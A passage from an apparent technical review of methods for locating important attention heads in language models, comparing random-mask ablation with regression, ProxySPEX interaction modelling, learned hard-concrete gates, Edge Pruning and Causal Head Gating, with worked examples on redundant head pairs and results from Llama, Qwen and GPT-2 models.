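| 0.02 | 20 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.8 points | 12,500 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 1 in 400 | 2 points | 2,000 |
| 0.10 | 102 | 1 in 100 | 4 points | 500 |
| 0.50 | 512 | 1 in 4 | 20 points | 20 |

Masks that remove half the heads would make the pair easy to find only if the model still worked without those heads. By the rough estimate for random heads on GSM8K, removing just 102 would lower the score by more than Llama 3.1 8B's entire score. Adding a term to the regression for each of the 523,776 pairs would not solve the problem, because a regression cannot estimate the joint effect of two heads that no mask removes together.

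The problem is much easier if a search has already found one of the two heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures each candidate's effect in the intact model and again with the known heads removed, then ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows. With the three name movers as the known heads, this ranking placed a true backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablation. Ranking only by the effect after removal, much as iterative greedy search does, reached 76%, because heads that were already important also rank high. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the method depends on removing the right heads first. It could find H if someone already suspected G, but it offers no way to find G. After a one-shot sweep of Llama 3.1 8B, it takes about 1,000 more evaluations.

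Chen and colleagues instead propose restoring components as well as removing them. They run the model on an altered prompt that leads to a different answer, then put back one component's output from the original prompt. An OR gate needs only one working input, so restoring either G or H would bring the effect back. Restoring finds every input of an OR gate but can miss inputs of an AND gate, while removal finds every input of an AND gate but can miss those of an OR gate. Using both therefore finds the inputs of both kinds of gate, and any input that only restoring finds belongs to an OR gate. With removal alone, greedy searches and learned masks can find some of an OR gate's inputs, but gradient estimates find none.

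Restoring a component requires a suitable altered prompt for each question, which is hard to provide when the model writes out a long solution. It is also done one component at a time, so a head that works only together with several others would still look useless.

### Boosted trees and the Fourier expansion

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, make high ablation fractions workable by searching only three layers at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, three layers contain 96 heads. Removing half of them takes out 48 heads, or less than 5% of the model, and any given pair is off together in a quarter of the masks. The method has five steps:

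1. Draw 5,000 random subsets of the 96 heads to keep, with every subset equally likely. Set the outputs of the other heads to zero, and scale up what remains in each layer to make up for the missing heads.
2. Measure the model's accuracy with each subset on the same questions.
3. Fit boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, to predict accuracy from the list of heads that are on.
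4. Convert the trees into a Fourier expansion and keep the largest terms.
5. Use the expansion to choose which heads to keep.

The Fourier expansion writes the score as a sum with one term for every possible set of heads. Let $s_j = 1$ if head $j$ is on and $s_j = -1$ if it is off. Then

$$f(s) = \sum_T c_T \prod_{j \in T} s_j$$

where $T$ runs over all sets of heads and $c_T$ is the coefficient of the set. The empty set gives the average score over all masks, a single head gives a separate effect, and a larger set gives an interaction. If the intact model scores 80 points, the expansion for G and H is

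$$f = 70 + 10\,s_G + 10\,s_H - 10\,s_G s_H$$

With both heads on, the score is $70 + 10 + 10 - 10 = 80$. With only G off, it is $70 - 10 + 10 + 10 = 80$, and with both off, it is $70 - 10 - 10 - 10 = 40$.

An additive regression on the same masks would find the two separate terms, so it would rank both heads as important. But without the interaction term, it would predict a loss of 20 points from removing G alone, when the true loss is zero. Ablating a high fraction of heads is therefore enough to find the important ones, but predicting which combinations the model can do without requires the interaction term.

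For 96 heads there are $2^{96}$ possible terms, too many to estimate. SPEX, an earlier method from Kang and colleagues, assumes that only a few are large and finds them with masks based on an error-correcting code. ProxySPEX also assumes that the terms form a hierarchy: when a set of parts has a large interaction, smaller sets of the same parts have large terms too. This lets it match SPEX with about a tenth as many runs. Butler and colleagues checked the hierarchy on movie-review and image-captioning tasks. When they removed one part from a set with a large coefficient, the smaller set also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time. The parts were words and image patches, though, and attention heads may behave differently.

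Decision trees suit this structure because they split the data on one head at a time. Masks with G on average 80 points and masks with G off average 60, so splitting on G is useful. Among the masks with G off, the average is 80 with H on and 40 with H off, so the next split is on H. The tree can be converted exactly to Fourier terms by taking the average of the two branches and half the difference between them at each split. For this tree, this gives the four coefficients above.

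Trees can fail when heads interact but have no separate effects. Suppose a model scores 80 with two heads on, 60 with either one removed, and 80 with both removed. The average score is 70 whether a given head is on or off, so splitting on either head alone does not improve a tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do worse on interactions without a hierarchy.

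The ProxySPEX experiment on attention heads used 231 high-school US history questions from MMLU, 120 to search for heads to keep and the other 111 to test the chosen heads. It covered layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32, with three different numbers of heads kept each time. ProxySPEX consistently retained more test accuracy than two baselines. One was Lasso, fitted to 5,000 random masks. The other drew 5,000 random sets of the required size and kept the best.

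A test with 111 questions has a standard error of about 4 points, so a small lead in one setting would mean little. The consistent result across three blocks and three sizes is more convincing, although every setting used the same questions and the same model. Since Lasso also had 5,000 masks, the gain probably comes from modelling interactions. MMLU also suits the method because, by the rough estimate from random removals, losing 48 heads lowers accuracy by only about 2 points, compared with 58 on GSM8K. On GSM8K, a masking fraction of one half might leave too few correct answers to learn from.

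Butler and colleagues also used the squared coefficients to measure how much of the expansion comes from interactions. The share from interactions between heads in the same layer rose markedly from the early block to the late one. Since heads in one layer cannot change each other's output, these interactions must arise where their outputs combine or in later computation. The method itself may create some of them, because scaling up the remaining heads in a layer makes each head's contribution depend on how many others in the layer are off. But the same scaling applied at every depth, so it does not obviously explain the rise.

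Searching three layers at a time also limits which pairs the method can find. Dividing the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B into 11 blocks would cover only 9% of all pairs, because the two heads in most pairs are in different blocks. Searching all 11 blocks would still take 55,000 evaluations, or about 26 hours on one GPU at the speed Butler and colleagues report, compared with half an hour for a one-shot sweep.

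### Finding the math heads without interactions

Bair and colleagues reply that they do not need to model interactions to find the few heads that matter most, which is their goal. They cite the earlier GSM8K comparison, in which ablating the heads from their additive search and ablating those from ProxySPEX lowered the score by almost the same amount (41.1 and 41.9 points). Ablating either set also lowered the score on the separate arithmetic test by 61.2 points.

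This supports their claim for the two dominant math heads, L16H21 and L15H13, but it is a weak comparison of the methods. ProxySPEX had a tenth of its original budget and an easier search, limited to layers 14 to 16. Bair and colleagues also tested only one ability and did not report how much the results varied between runs. Measuring the damage from removing five heads is also a poor test of ProxySPEX's main advantage, since two heads with large separate effects can account for most of the damage.

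The search results suggest that interactions between heads matter in this model. Iterative greedy search lists L18H18 third for GSM8K, after the two dominant heads, and third again for arithmetic, in a search with different questions. Neither the one-shot sweeps nor the random-mask searches placed it in their top five for either task. If the third choice were only noise, the two iterative searches would agree on it about once in a thousand times. More likely, L18H18 partly makes up for L16H21 and L15H13, so it becomes important only when they are off. It is two layers after L16H21, as expected if this is self-repair, and outside the block that ProxySPEX searched.

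Bair and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it could be tested in only a few evaluations by removing L18H18 with and without the two dominant heads. Running another 100 to 300 masks in an additive search, with L16H21 and L15H13 off in every mask, could reveal other backups.

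## Learning a mask by gradient descent

A random-mask search removes small groups of heads and then works out which removals hurt performance. Gradient descent improves a single mask step by step, adjusting all its entries at once to reduce an error. Each entry's adjustment depends on the current mask values of the other heads, so the method can find backup heads that a sweep and an additive regression both miss. A learned mask usually ends with many heads off, so it shows which heads are sufficient for a task, rather than which are necessary.

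### A gate on every head

Gradient descent makes many small changes, so it cannot work directly with entries that are either on or off. Instead, each head $h$ gets a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1. The model's own weights stay frozen and only the gates change, which in Llama 3.1 8B means 1,024 trainable numbers instead of eight billion. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(g) + \lambda\, C(g)$$

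The task loss measures how badly the gated model performs. It is usually the negative log-probability of the correct text, or the distance between the gated model's predictions and the intact model's. The penalty $C$ grows as gates open, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without a penalty, the gate of a head that doesn't affect the task loss would get no gradient and stay near its starting value.

The redundant heads G and H from the previous section are a good test case. Removing either one costs nothing and removing both costs 40 points, so the loss from partly closing them is roughly

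$$40\,(1 - g_G)(1 - g_H)$$

Suppose the penalty is 4 points times the sum of the two gates. While both gates are fully open, closing one slightly does no damage, so the penalty starts to close them. At 0.9 each, the task loss pulls each gate open with a strength of $40 \times 0.1 = 4$, which balances the penalty. This balance is unstable. If G is at 0.95 and H at 0.85, the pull on G is $40 \times 0.15 = 6$ and the pull on H is $40 \times 0.05 = 2$, so G opens fully and H closes. The final mask keeps one of the two heads, while a sweep would have found neither. Which head it keeps depends on chance and may differ between runs.

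Fractional gates have a drawback. A head with a gate of 0.3 still passes on all its information, only more faintly, and later layers may still be able to use it. A penalty on the sum of the gates allows this, because it falls whenever a gate closes partway. The L0 penalty instead counts the gates that are not zero:

$$C(g) = \sum_h \mathbf{1}[g_h \neq 0]$$

This penalty counts the nonzero gates, so lowering a gate from 1 to 0.3 doesn't change it, while closing the gate completely reduces it by one unit. Because the count changes only when a gate reaches or leaves zero, it has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

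### The hard concrete distribution

The usual solution is to make each gate random and to penalise the probability that it is open. Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced a distribution for this purpose in 2018, called the hard concrete distribution, to prune individual weights. Each gate has one trainable number, $\log \alpha$. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, draw a gate $z$ in four steps:

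1. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
2. Compute $s = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{2}{3} \log \tfrac{u}{1-u} + \log \alpha\right)$, where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
3. Stretch the result so that it runs from −0.1 to 1.1: $\tilde{s} = 1.2\,s - 0.1$.
4. Set everything below 0 to exactly 0 and everything above 1 to exactly 1.

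The last two steps make exact zeros and ones possible. The table gives the probabilities that follow from these formulas.

| $\log \alpha$ | Gate exactly 0 | Gate in between | Gate exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| −3 | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| 0 | 3% | 95% | 3% |
| 3 | 0% | 29% | 71% |
| 5 | 0% | 2% | 98% |

The gate is above zero when $s$ is above 1/12, so the probability that it is open is

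$$P(z > 0) = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{3}{2}(\log \alpha + \log 11)\right)$$

This probability changes smoothly with $\log \alpha$. Its sum over all heads is the expected number of open gates, which replaces the count in the objective. The task loss also has a usable gradient, because for a given $u$ the gate's value changes smoothly with $\log \alpha$ until it reaches 0 or 1.

The randomness also discourages half-open gates. The value of a gate with $\log \alpha = 0$ varies from sample to sample, so later layers receive a signal of unpredictable strength, which tends to raise the task loss. Gates near either end of the table vary little. Voita and colleagues, who brought the method to attention heads in 2019, found that nearly all their gates ended up almost completely closed or completely open, although their objective did not directly reward fully open gates.

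Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) learn a mask without random gates in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a study from OpenAI. They give each component a number between −1 and 1 and switch the component on if the number is positive. This step function has no slope either, so they compute gradients with the slope of a sigmoid instead. The gradients are therefore approximate, but the mask consists of zeros and ones throughout training. They also tried hard concrete gates but could not get better results with them.

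### Rounding the gates

After training, every gate has to become 0 or 1. Voita and colleagues compare each gate's probabilities of being exactly 0 and exactly 1, and set it to the more probable value. Bhaskar and colleagues average all the gates and treat the average as the share to keep, so an average of 0.1 means keeping the top 10%. They then search for the threshold that keeps this share. The threshold usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8.

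Rounding can change the model's behaviour. If many gates are still half open, the gated model's performance may depend partly on weak signals that rounding removes. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), which applies Bhaskar and colleagues' method to connections between components, picks the threshold that removes 98% of the connections. This threshold does not guarantee that the remaining connections form an unbroken path from the input to the output. The loss has to be measured again after rounding because the rounded mask is the one that matters.

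### The first learned masks for heads

Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained translation model, added hard concrete gates to the 48 heads of its encoder, and continued training with the penalty. On news and web text, this produced the 10-head encoder mentioned at the start. On film subtitles, which are simpler, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU points of the full model.

The heads that remained longest had recognisable functions. Some attended to the neighbouring word, some linked grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. A model with 17 heads left still had all of these functions.

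However, Voita and colleagues trained the encoder's weights along with the gates, so the remaining heads and the MLPs could adapt to compensate for the heads being removed. They froze the decoder to prevent it from compensating as well. The result shows how few heads an encoder needs after it has adapted, but not that the original model used only those 10 heads to translate. Finding the heads that an existing model uses requires keeping its weights frozen, as the later methods described here do.

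The L0 penalty is also preferable when the weights are trained along with the gates. With a penalty on the sum of the gates, training could lower a gate from 1 to 0.1 and multiply the head's output weights by ten, which would cut that gate's penalty by 90% without changing the computation.

### Three ways to control the size

Voita and colleagues controlled the number of heads kept through the penalty weight $\lambda$. They couldn't know in advance how many heads a given $\lambda$ would keep, so they trained with a range of values. This takes many runs but produces a curve of performance against the number of heads kept.

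Bhaskar and colleagues set a target instead. Their method, Edge Pruning, puts gates on the connections between components, and when a gate closes, the connection carries its value from an edited prompt instead of zero. If $s$ is the share of connections removed so far and $t$ is the target, the penalty is

$$\lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

Training also adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, but in the direction that increases the penalty. While too few connections have been removed, both weights grow, which strengthens the pressure to remove more. The target share of removed connections rises gradually from zero, over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps for GPT-2 small. Runs usually settle slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues sometimes set it above 1, which no mask can reach, so that more connections are removed.

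The table compares Edge Pruning with greedy removal, which tests one connection at a time, and with linear gradient estimates like those described earlier. Each method removed 96.6% of GPT-2 small's connections for the task with sentences about two people. The distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when the pruned model's predictions match the full model's. Guessing between the two names would give a distance of about 0.69.

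| Method | Distance, 200 examples | Time | Distance, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy removal | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| Gradient estimates | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Both older methods, gradient estimates and greedy removal, did worse than guessing. The gradient estimates score every connection in the intact model, so they don't account for how removing nearly everything else changes which connections matter. Greedy removal tests each connection with the earlier removals in place, but it removes them one at a time and never puts one back. Edge Pruning adjusts all the connections together. Its running time hardly rises with more examples because Bhaskar and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed.

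The method also works on much larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, a programming model with 3.9 million connections, it found 1,041 that were enough for 79.25% accuracy on true-or-false logic puzzles, compared with 82% for the full model. That run took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs. Learning gates for heads alone takes far less compute, since there are only one or two thousand heads.

A third option is to fix the performance and look for the smallest mask that achieves it. Gao and colleagues set a target loss of 0.15 on simple two-choice questions about Python code, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Their objective is the task loss plus a small penalty for each component kept. After training, they adjust the number of components by bisection until the mask just reaches the target. The resulting number is sometimes far from the number kept at the end of training.

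Fixing the loss makes mask sizes comparable across models. In models that Gao and colleagues trained to have mostly zero weights, the smallest masks had about one sixteenth as many connections as in ordinary models of similar ability. Saying that a task needs 50 heads means little without the loss those heads achieve, so a target loss is the best choice for comparing tasks or models. A fixed target share is better for comparing search methods, as in the table above.

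### When the penalty is too weak or too strong

If the penalty is weak, the gates of heads that contribute nothing stay open, and the mask keeps too many heads. Bhaskar and colleagues had this problem at first, with too many connections still on when their runs ended. They solved it by adding a second set of gates, one per component, each of which can switch off all of that component's outgoing connections at once.

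A strong penalty closes gates that the task needs, and they can be hard to reopen. If head A passes information to head B and both gates are closed, opening either one alone doesn't help, so the task loss provides no gradient to open either. Gao and colleagues saw an extreme case when they used hard concrete gates to train models with few non-zero weights. A strong penalty often switched off all the weights, and the model stopped learning. They prevented this by limiting how far the penalty could fall.

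The speed at which the sparsity target rises also matters. For a small model built to reverse lists, Bhaskar and colleagues found it easy to remove too many or too few connections. Raising the target slowly, over 5,900 of 6,000 steps, fixed this, and the method then recovered the known correct connections exactly.

Gao and colleagues had so much trouble with the settings that they tuned them automatically for each combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time. The results were poor at first and much better by the end. A single mask learned with default settings may therefore be much larger than necessary. As with random masks, the compute for one run does not include the search for good settings.

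### Two fits with opposite penalties

A single learned mask can't show which heads are useful and which merely have gates that stayed open. Causal Head Gating (Nam et al., NeurIPS 2025) separates them by training the gates twice from the same starting point, once pushing them towards open and once towards closed.

The method uses ordinary gates between 0 and 1 without randomness, and the model's weights stay frozen. With $G_h$ as the gate of head $h$, Nam and colleagues minimise

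$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term is the negative log-probability of the target text $y$ after the prompt $x$. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid, which is large and positive for an open gate and large and negative for a closed one. They clip it so that the push stays weak compared with the task loss. The fit has three stages:

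1. Train the gates with $\lambda = 0$, to find a shared starting point.
2. From there, train with $\lambda > 0$, which pushes gates open. Call the result $G^+$.
3. From the same starting point, train with $\lambda < 0$, which pushes gates closed. Call the result $G^-$.

If a head helps with the task, its gate stays open even when the regularization term pushes it to close. If a head harms performance, its gate stays closed even when the term pushes it to open. If a head makes no difference, its gate moves in whichever direction the term pushes it.

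| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ | performance falls |
| Interfering | low | low | $1 - G^+$ | performance rises |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ (1 - G^-)$ | no change |

For example, a head with $G^+ = 0.98$ and $G^- = 0.03$ has an irrelevance score of 0.95. The paper's text also gives the formula with $G^+$ and $G^-$ swapped, but that would give this head a score near zero, so the version in the table is correct.

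Other descriptions of the method contain a more serious mix-up. The code package listed on PyPI as *Causal Head Gating (CHG)* describes a positive penalty as closing gates, the opposite of the original paper's convention. It also swaps two definitions, describing interfering heads as those that open under one push and close under the other, and irrelevant heads as those that stay closed under both. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same swap. The original paper's definitions are the logical ones, since a head whose gate follows every push cannot be doing much harm.

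Ren and colleagues use the method to make models less confident in wrong answers. They combine the heads that facilitate confident errors with all the heads that do not facilitate confident correct answers, then switch off the six to eight with the highest scores. They report that this improves calibration in three models and maintains accuracy. But they score each head by the larger of its two gates. Heads that interfere with correct answers have two low gates, so they rank last and almost always stay on. Removing them therefore can't explain the improvement. Ren and colleagues also fit the gates on fewer than 50 examples, which is very few for 1,024 gates.

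### How useful a facilitating head must be

Facilitating heads can differ enormously in importance. Suppose that opening a head's gate lowers the task loss by $c$ in total, along a straight line. Training adjusts $z = \sigma^{-1}(G)$, so the pull of the task loss on $z$ is

$$c\,G\,(1 - G)$$

This pull is largest for a half-open gate, where it equals $c/4$. The penalty pulls the other way with constant strength $|\lambda|$. If $c$ is less than $4|\lambda|$, the penalty is stronger at every position and the gate closes. If $c$ is greater, a gate that starts half open will open further before it settles.

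Ren and colleagues weight the penalty by 0.1 divided by the number of heads, so the cutoff for Llama 3.1 8B is $4 \times 0.1 / 1024 \approx 0.0004$. A head that raises the probability of each correct token by only 0.04% would count as facilitating, just like a head the model cannot work without. The real cutoff is probably higher, because random variation between batches can hide such a small effect. Still, a gate mostly shows whether a head helps by more than some small amount, not how much it helps.

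This may explain the large sets that Nam and colleagues found. They fitted gates for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, one of them trained to follow instructions. The tasks were math problems with written solutions, syntax questions and common-sense questions. A head counts as facilitating here if its score is at least 0.5. On average, 52.6% of heads were facilitating and 39.0% irrelevant for math, compared with 27.4% and 64.6% for common sense and 25.6% and 63.0% for syntax.

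Bair and colleagues, by contrast, found two dominant heads for math in Llama 3.1 8B. The findings are compatible, because a regression on random masks picks out the few largest effects, while the gates also pick up small ones. Nam and colleagues also say that writing out a solution takes skills besides math, such as reading English, reasoning in steps and formatting equations, so their set probably includes universal heads.

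To check the labels, they started from the $G^+$ mask and compared the model with the highest-scoring heads fully off and fully on. Ablating facilitating heads lowered the log-probability of the correct text, ablating irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and ablating interfering heads raised it. The labels therefore correctly describe what the heads do in a model with that mask, but the same head could behave differently in the intact model, where other heads are on.

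A second check used heads that other researchers had identified by swapping head outputs between matched prompts. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, these heads had much higher facilitation scores than other heads, both on simple word tasks such as antonyms ($t = 8.52$) and on abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB ($t = 11.18$). Nam and colleagues used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, because a head that was facilitating in one fit was often irrelevant in another.

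### Several sufficient sets for one task

Nam and colleagues repeated every fit with ten random seeds. If each task had a single set of important heads, all ten fits would select it. The last three columns of the table show how often heads in Llama 3.1 8B received the same label.

| Task | Facilitating in one fit (average of four models) | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in at least one |
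|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 1.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 18.7% | 60.3% | 22.2% |
| Math | 52.6% | 25.3% | 75.0% | 21.2% |

For syntax, only about 14 of the 1,024 heads were facilitating in all ten fits, but about 700 were facilitating in at least one. The last two percentages for syntax add up to 127.7%, so at least 27.7% of the heads helped in one fit and did harm in another. The smaller models gave similar results for syntax. For common sense, their sets were even less stable, with only 3.0% to 4.5% of heads facilitating in all ten fits.

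However, the sets are not completely random. If each fit had picked a quarter of the heads at random, 94% of heads would have appeared in at least one of the ten fits, and almost none in all ten. The math sets are far more stable than that, with a quarter of the heads appearing in all ten.

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sufficient sets with little overlap, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are on. The heads G and H would produce this pattern. In some fits G would be facilitating and H irrelevant, and in others H would be facilitating and G irrelevant, even though the heads themselves were the same in every fit.

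Part of the variation may come from gates getting stuck during training and from chance. A sigmoid is nearly flat when a gate is close to 0 or 1, so a gate can stay near its starting value. A head with a tiny effect can also fall on either side of the cutoff by chance. To test this directly, one could round each of the ten masks, measure its loss, then remove from each set the heads that the other sets lack and measure the loss again. A rise in loss every time would mean the sets are true alternatives, while little change would mean the extra heads are unnecessary.

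Independent experiments with Edge Pruning also suggest that different masks can work for the same task. Bhaskar and colleagues ran it from 12 random starting points on each of three tasks in GPT-2 small. The masks for each task were almost equal in size and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, but any two typically shared only 50% to 70% of the connections found in either. This is much more overlap than Nam and colleagues found for syntax heads, though they compared heads rather than connections, and the Edge Pruning tasks were narrower.

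This variation matters whenever a study compares two learned masks. In CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues found one mask for prompts with an instruction and another for prompts with worked examples. The masks shared 653 connections, about 35% of all the connections in either mask. Two fits for the same kind of prompt might also differ considerably, so without repeated runs it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the prompts.

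For a task with several sufficient sets, the phrase "the important heads" can mean at least three things:

- Heads in every sufficient set are necessary. If the model could work without such a head, the remaining heads would form a sufficient set that did not include it.
- Heads in one particular set are enough to do the task, but some may have substitutes.
- Heads in at least one set can contribute under some conditions. For the syntax task, this is more than two thirds of the model.

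Ten fits find only some of the sufficient sets, so an eleventh might leave out some of the heads common to all ten. For syntax in Llama 3.1 8B, 14 heads are common to all ten, so 14 is probably an upper estimate of the number necessary at this loss. Counting the heads in a single mask would have given an estimate of about 260.

Connections can also look more important in a mask than they are in the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues removed single connections from their masks and from the full GPT-2 small. Connections that mattered in the full model also mattered in the mask, but some mattered only in the mask, perhaps because the search had switched off their backups. The researchers recommend checking any conclusion from a mask on the full model.

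### Separating two parts of a task

An ordinary fit finds every head that a task needs, whatever its function. To separate the functions, Nam and colleagues developed a contrastive version, which looks for a mask that preserves one version of a task and destroys another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \mathcal{L}(G;\, D_R, \lambda) - \mathcal{L}(G;\, D_F, \lambda)$$

$D_R$ is the data to retain and $D_F$ is the data to forget. The two penalties in the printed formula are identical and cancel, leaving only the difference between the two task losses. The paper specifies a negative $\lambda$, so the actual fits presumably included one of the penalties.

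Nam and colleagues used six word tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital, each in two versions. In one, the prompt contained ten examples and the model had to infer the task. In the other, the prompt stated the task and gave one example. They trained a mask on five of the tasks to destroy the model's performance on one version while preserving it on the other, then tested the mask on the sixth task.

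In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, accuracy on the version to forget fell to zero or close to it, even though the mask was not trained on the test task. The version to keep retained most of its accuracy on four of the six tasks when it used ten examples, and on three when it used instructions. For turning singular nouns into plurals, the mask meant to keep the ten-example version lowered accuracy on that version only from 98% to 92%, and lowered accuracy on the instruction version from 98% to 0%. The reverse mask worked badly because it also lowered accuracy on the instruction version, which it was meant to keep, from 98% to 21%.

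The successes are good evidence that some heads infer a task from examples and others follow instructions, because the result carried over to a new task. The failures suggest that the two groups overlap for some tasks, though the training objective may also contribute. It rewards every increase in the loss on the forgotten version, even after the model has failed completely on it, so training can sacrifice some performance on the retained version to raise that loss further.

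### Learned masks and random masks compared

| | Random masks with regression | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | forward passes only | forward and backward passes |
| Score | any, including accuracy | must change smoothly |
| Heads off | about 1% to 5% per mask | often most heads by the end |
| Main result | a ranking by damage done | a set that is enough for the task |
| Redundant pair | usually misses both heads | keeps at least one |
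| Meaning of "100 masks" | 100 measurements for one answer | 100 separate answers |

Backward passes need more memory than forward passes alone, because they require storing the intermediate results of every layer. They also require access to the model's internals in a form that supports gradients. A random-mask search needs only a way to switch heads off, and it can use any score, such as the number of swear words in an answer.

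Learned masks have a speed advantage on tasks with long answers. Measuring accuracy on GSM8K requires the model to write each solution one token at a time, while training gates only requires it to read a correct solution and predict all the tokens in a single pass. Nam and colleagues report that a fit takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters. But predicting the next word of a correct solution is easier than writing one. A gated model can have a low loss and still fail on GSM8K if it makes an early mistake and cannot recover, so the final test should use the model's own answers.

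The two methods can give different results for the same head without either being wrong. A random mask leaves nearly all the other heads on, so a head with a good backup looks unimportant. A learned mask may turn the backup off, which makes the head essential. Removing a head that ranks high in a random-mask search hurts the model's performance, but a set of such heads is usually not enough to do the task.

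One more evaluation, with the learned set off and everything else on, tests whether the set is necessary. Gao and colleagues ran this test on their masks and performance collapsed, so in their models the selected components were both sufficient and necessary as a group. In an ordinary model, a large drop would not show that every head in the set is necessary. For example, removing A, B and C from the invented four-head model breaks it, but C is not necessary on its own because D can substitute for it.

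The word "mask" has two meanings here, which can confuse comparisons of settings. In Bair and colleagues' searches, 100 masks are 100 fixed patterns of removed heads, and one regression combines their scores into a single ranking. In the PyPI package, `num_masks=10` means ten sets of gates, each with its own starting point and its own complete answer. An example there trains them for 500 updates without a penalty and 500 with one. Adding random masks makes the single ranking less noisy, while adding learned masks shows how many different answers there are. Averaging the learned masks could hide the most useful result, that G and H alternate across them.

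## Turning scores into a set of heads

Rounding the gates turns a learned mask into a set of heads. A sweep or a regression instead gives every head a score, and the usual rule is to take the $k$ heads with the highest scores. This rule doesn't specify how large $k$ should be or whether damage to other tasks should count against a head.

### Why five heads

Bair and colleagues give two reasons for taking five heads. Removing more heads brings diminishing returns, and usually fewer than five matter much to a task, so taking five leaves room for errors in the search. The table shows how many points Llama 3.1 8B lost as they removed the heads found by one search per task, starting at the top of each list.

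| Heads removed | Math (GSM8K) | Swearing on request | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1 | 81.8 | 18.6 |
| 2 | 30.7 | 75.0 | 28.3 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 90.1 | 31.9 |
| 4 | 39.6 | 95.3 | 37.2 |
| 5 | 48.4 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

The math column does not flatten within five heads, although Bair and colleagues see a clear plateau in their plot of the math results. Removing the second head adds 2.6 points to the loss, the third 3.1, the fourth 5.8 and the fifth 8.8. The loss must level off eventually, because the model without these five heads solves only 30.1% of the problems and cannot lose more than that. A plateau would therefore not prove that the model has no more math heads. The other two columns do level off, and in both, removing four heads does more damage than removing five.

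The order of the list explains the late rise. For what appears to be the same math run, Bair and colleagues list L15H13, L16H2, L12H12, L16H21 and L13H18. L16H21, one of the two dominant math heads, came only fourth, and L13H18, which the one-shot sweep ranked third, came fifth. L16H2 and L12H12 are in none of the other GSM8K lists, so they are probably in this one by chance. A set of three would have missed L16H21, which supports the second reason for taking five heads.

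The spare places also let irrelevant heads into the set, but a few more evaluations can find them. Quirke removed all 31 combinations of the heads in each five-head set. Removing L23H12 alone caused most of the damage in the arithmetic set for Qwen 2.5 7B, while the damage in the set for questions about digits in Llama 3 8B depended on removing several heads together. Putting the heads back one at a time takes only five evaluations. If the score does not recover when a head is put back, that head was probably irrelevant. Two heads in a chain would both look irrelevant, because putting one back does not help while the other is off. It is therefore safer to drop one head and test the rest again than to drop several at once.

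Such tests need more than 100 questions. If removing one more head changes 10% of the answers, the added loss has a standard error of about 3 points on 100 questions, as large as the contributions of the second and third math heads. On the full GSM8K test of 1,319 questions, the standard error is about 0.9 points.

The ranking can account for this uncertainty. *ObserverBench* (2026), a benchmark for predictions about interventions in models, selects heads by a lower bootstrap bound. The bootstrap recalculates a head's effect on many random resamples of the prompts, and the lower bound is a value that nearly all the results exceed. A head with an average effect of 0.30 and a lower bound of 0.02 would rank below one with an average of 0.20 and a lower bound of 0.15. The benchmark also takes at most two heads from any layer, which spreads the set across the model but can exclude heads that matter.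 In Qwen 2.5 3B, for example, the first three math heads that Bair and colleagues found are all in layer 27.

### Counting damage to other tasks

Ranking heads by damage alone puts universal heads near the top. Bair and colleagues filter these out by hand, using judgement, but some heads with broad effects get through. In Qwen 2.5 7B, L0H25 is in the final lists for both math and rhyming, and it is also first in Quirke's ranking for factual questions in the same model.

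Quirke builds the comparison into the score. If $\Delta_f(h)$ is the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer on task $f$ when head $h$ is off, the head's selectivity is

$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h)$$

The second term is the damage to whichever other task suffers most. Quirke ranked heads this way for six kinds of prompt in three models, then applied the same formula to each set of five heads. Of the 18 sets, 13 were clearly selective, two were selective but removing them also did broader damage, and three failed. The worst failure was arithmetic in Mistral 7B, where removing the set caused damage of 0.951 on arithmetic and 0.953 on another task. Nearly all of that damage came from one head, L0H29, which has a selectivity of 0.001 and causes damage of 0.877 when removed by itself. Requiring a minimum selectivity for each head would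 have excluded it.

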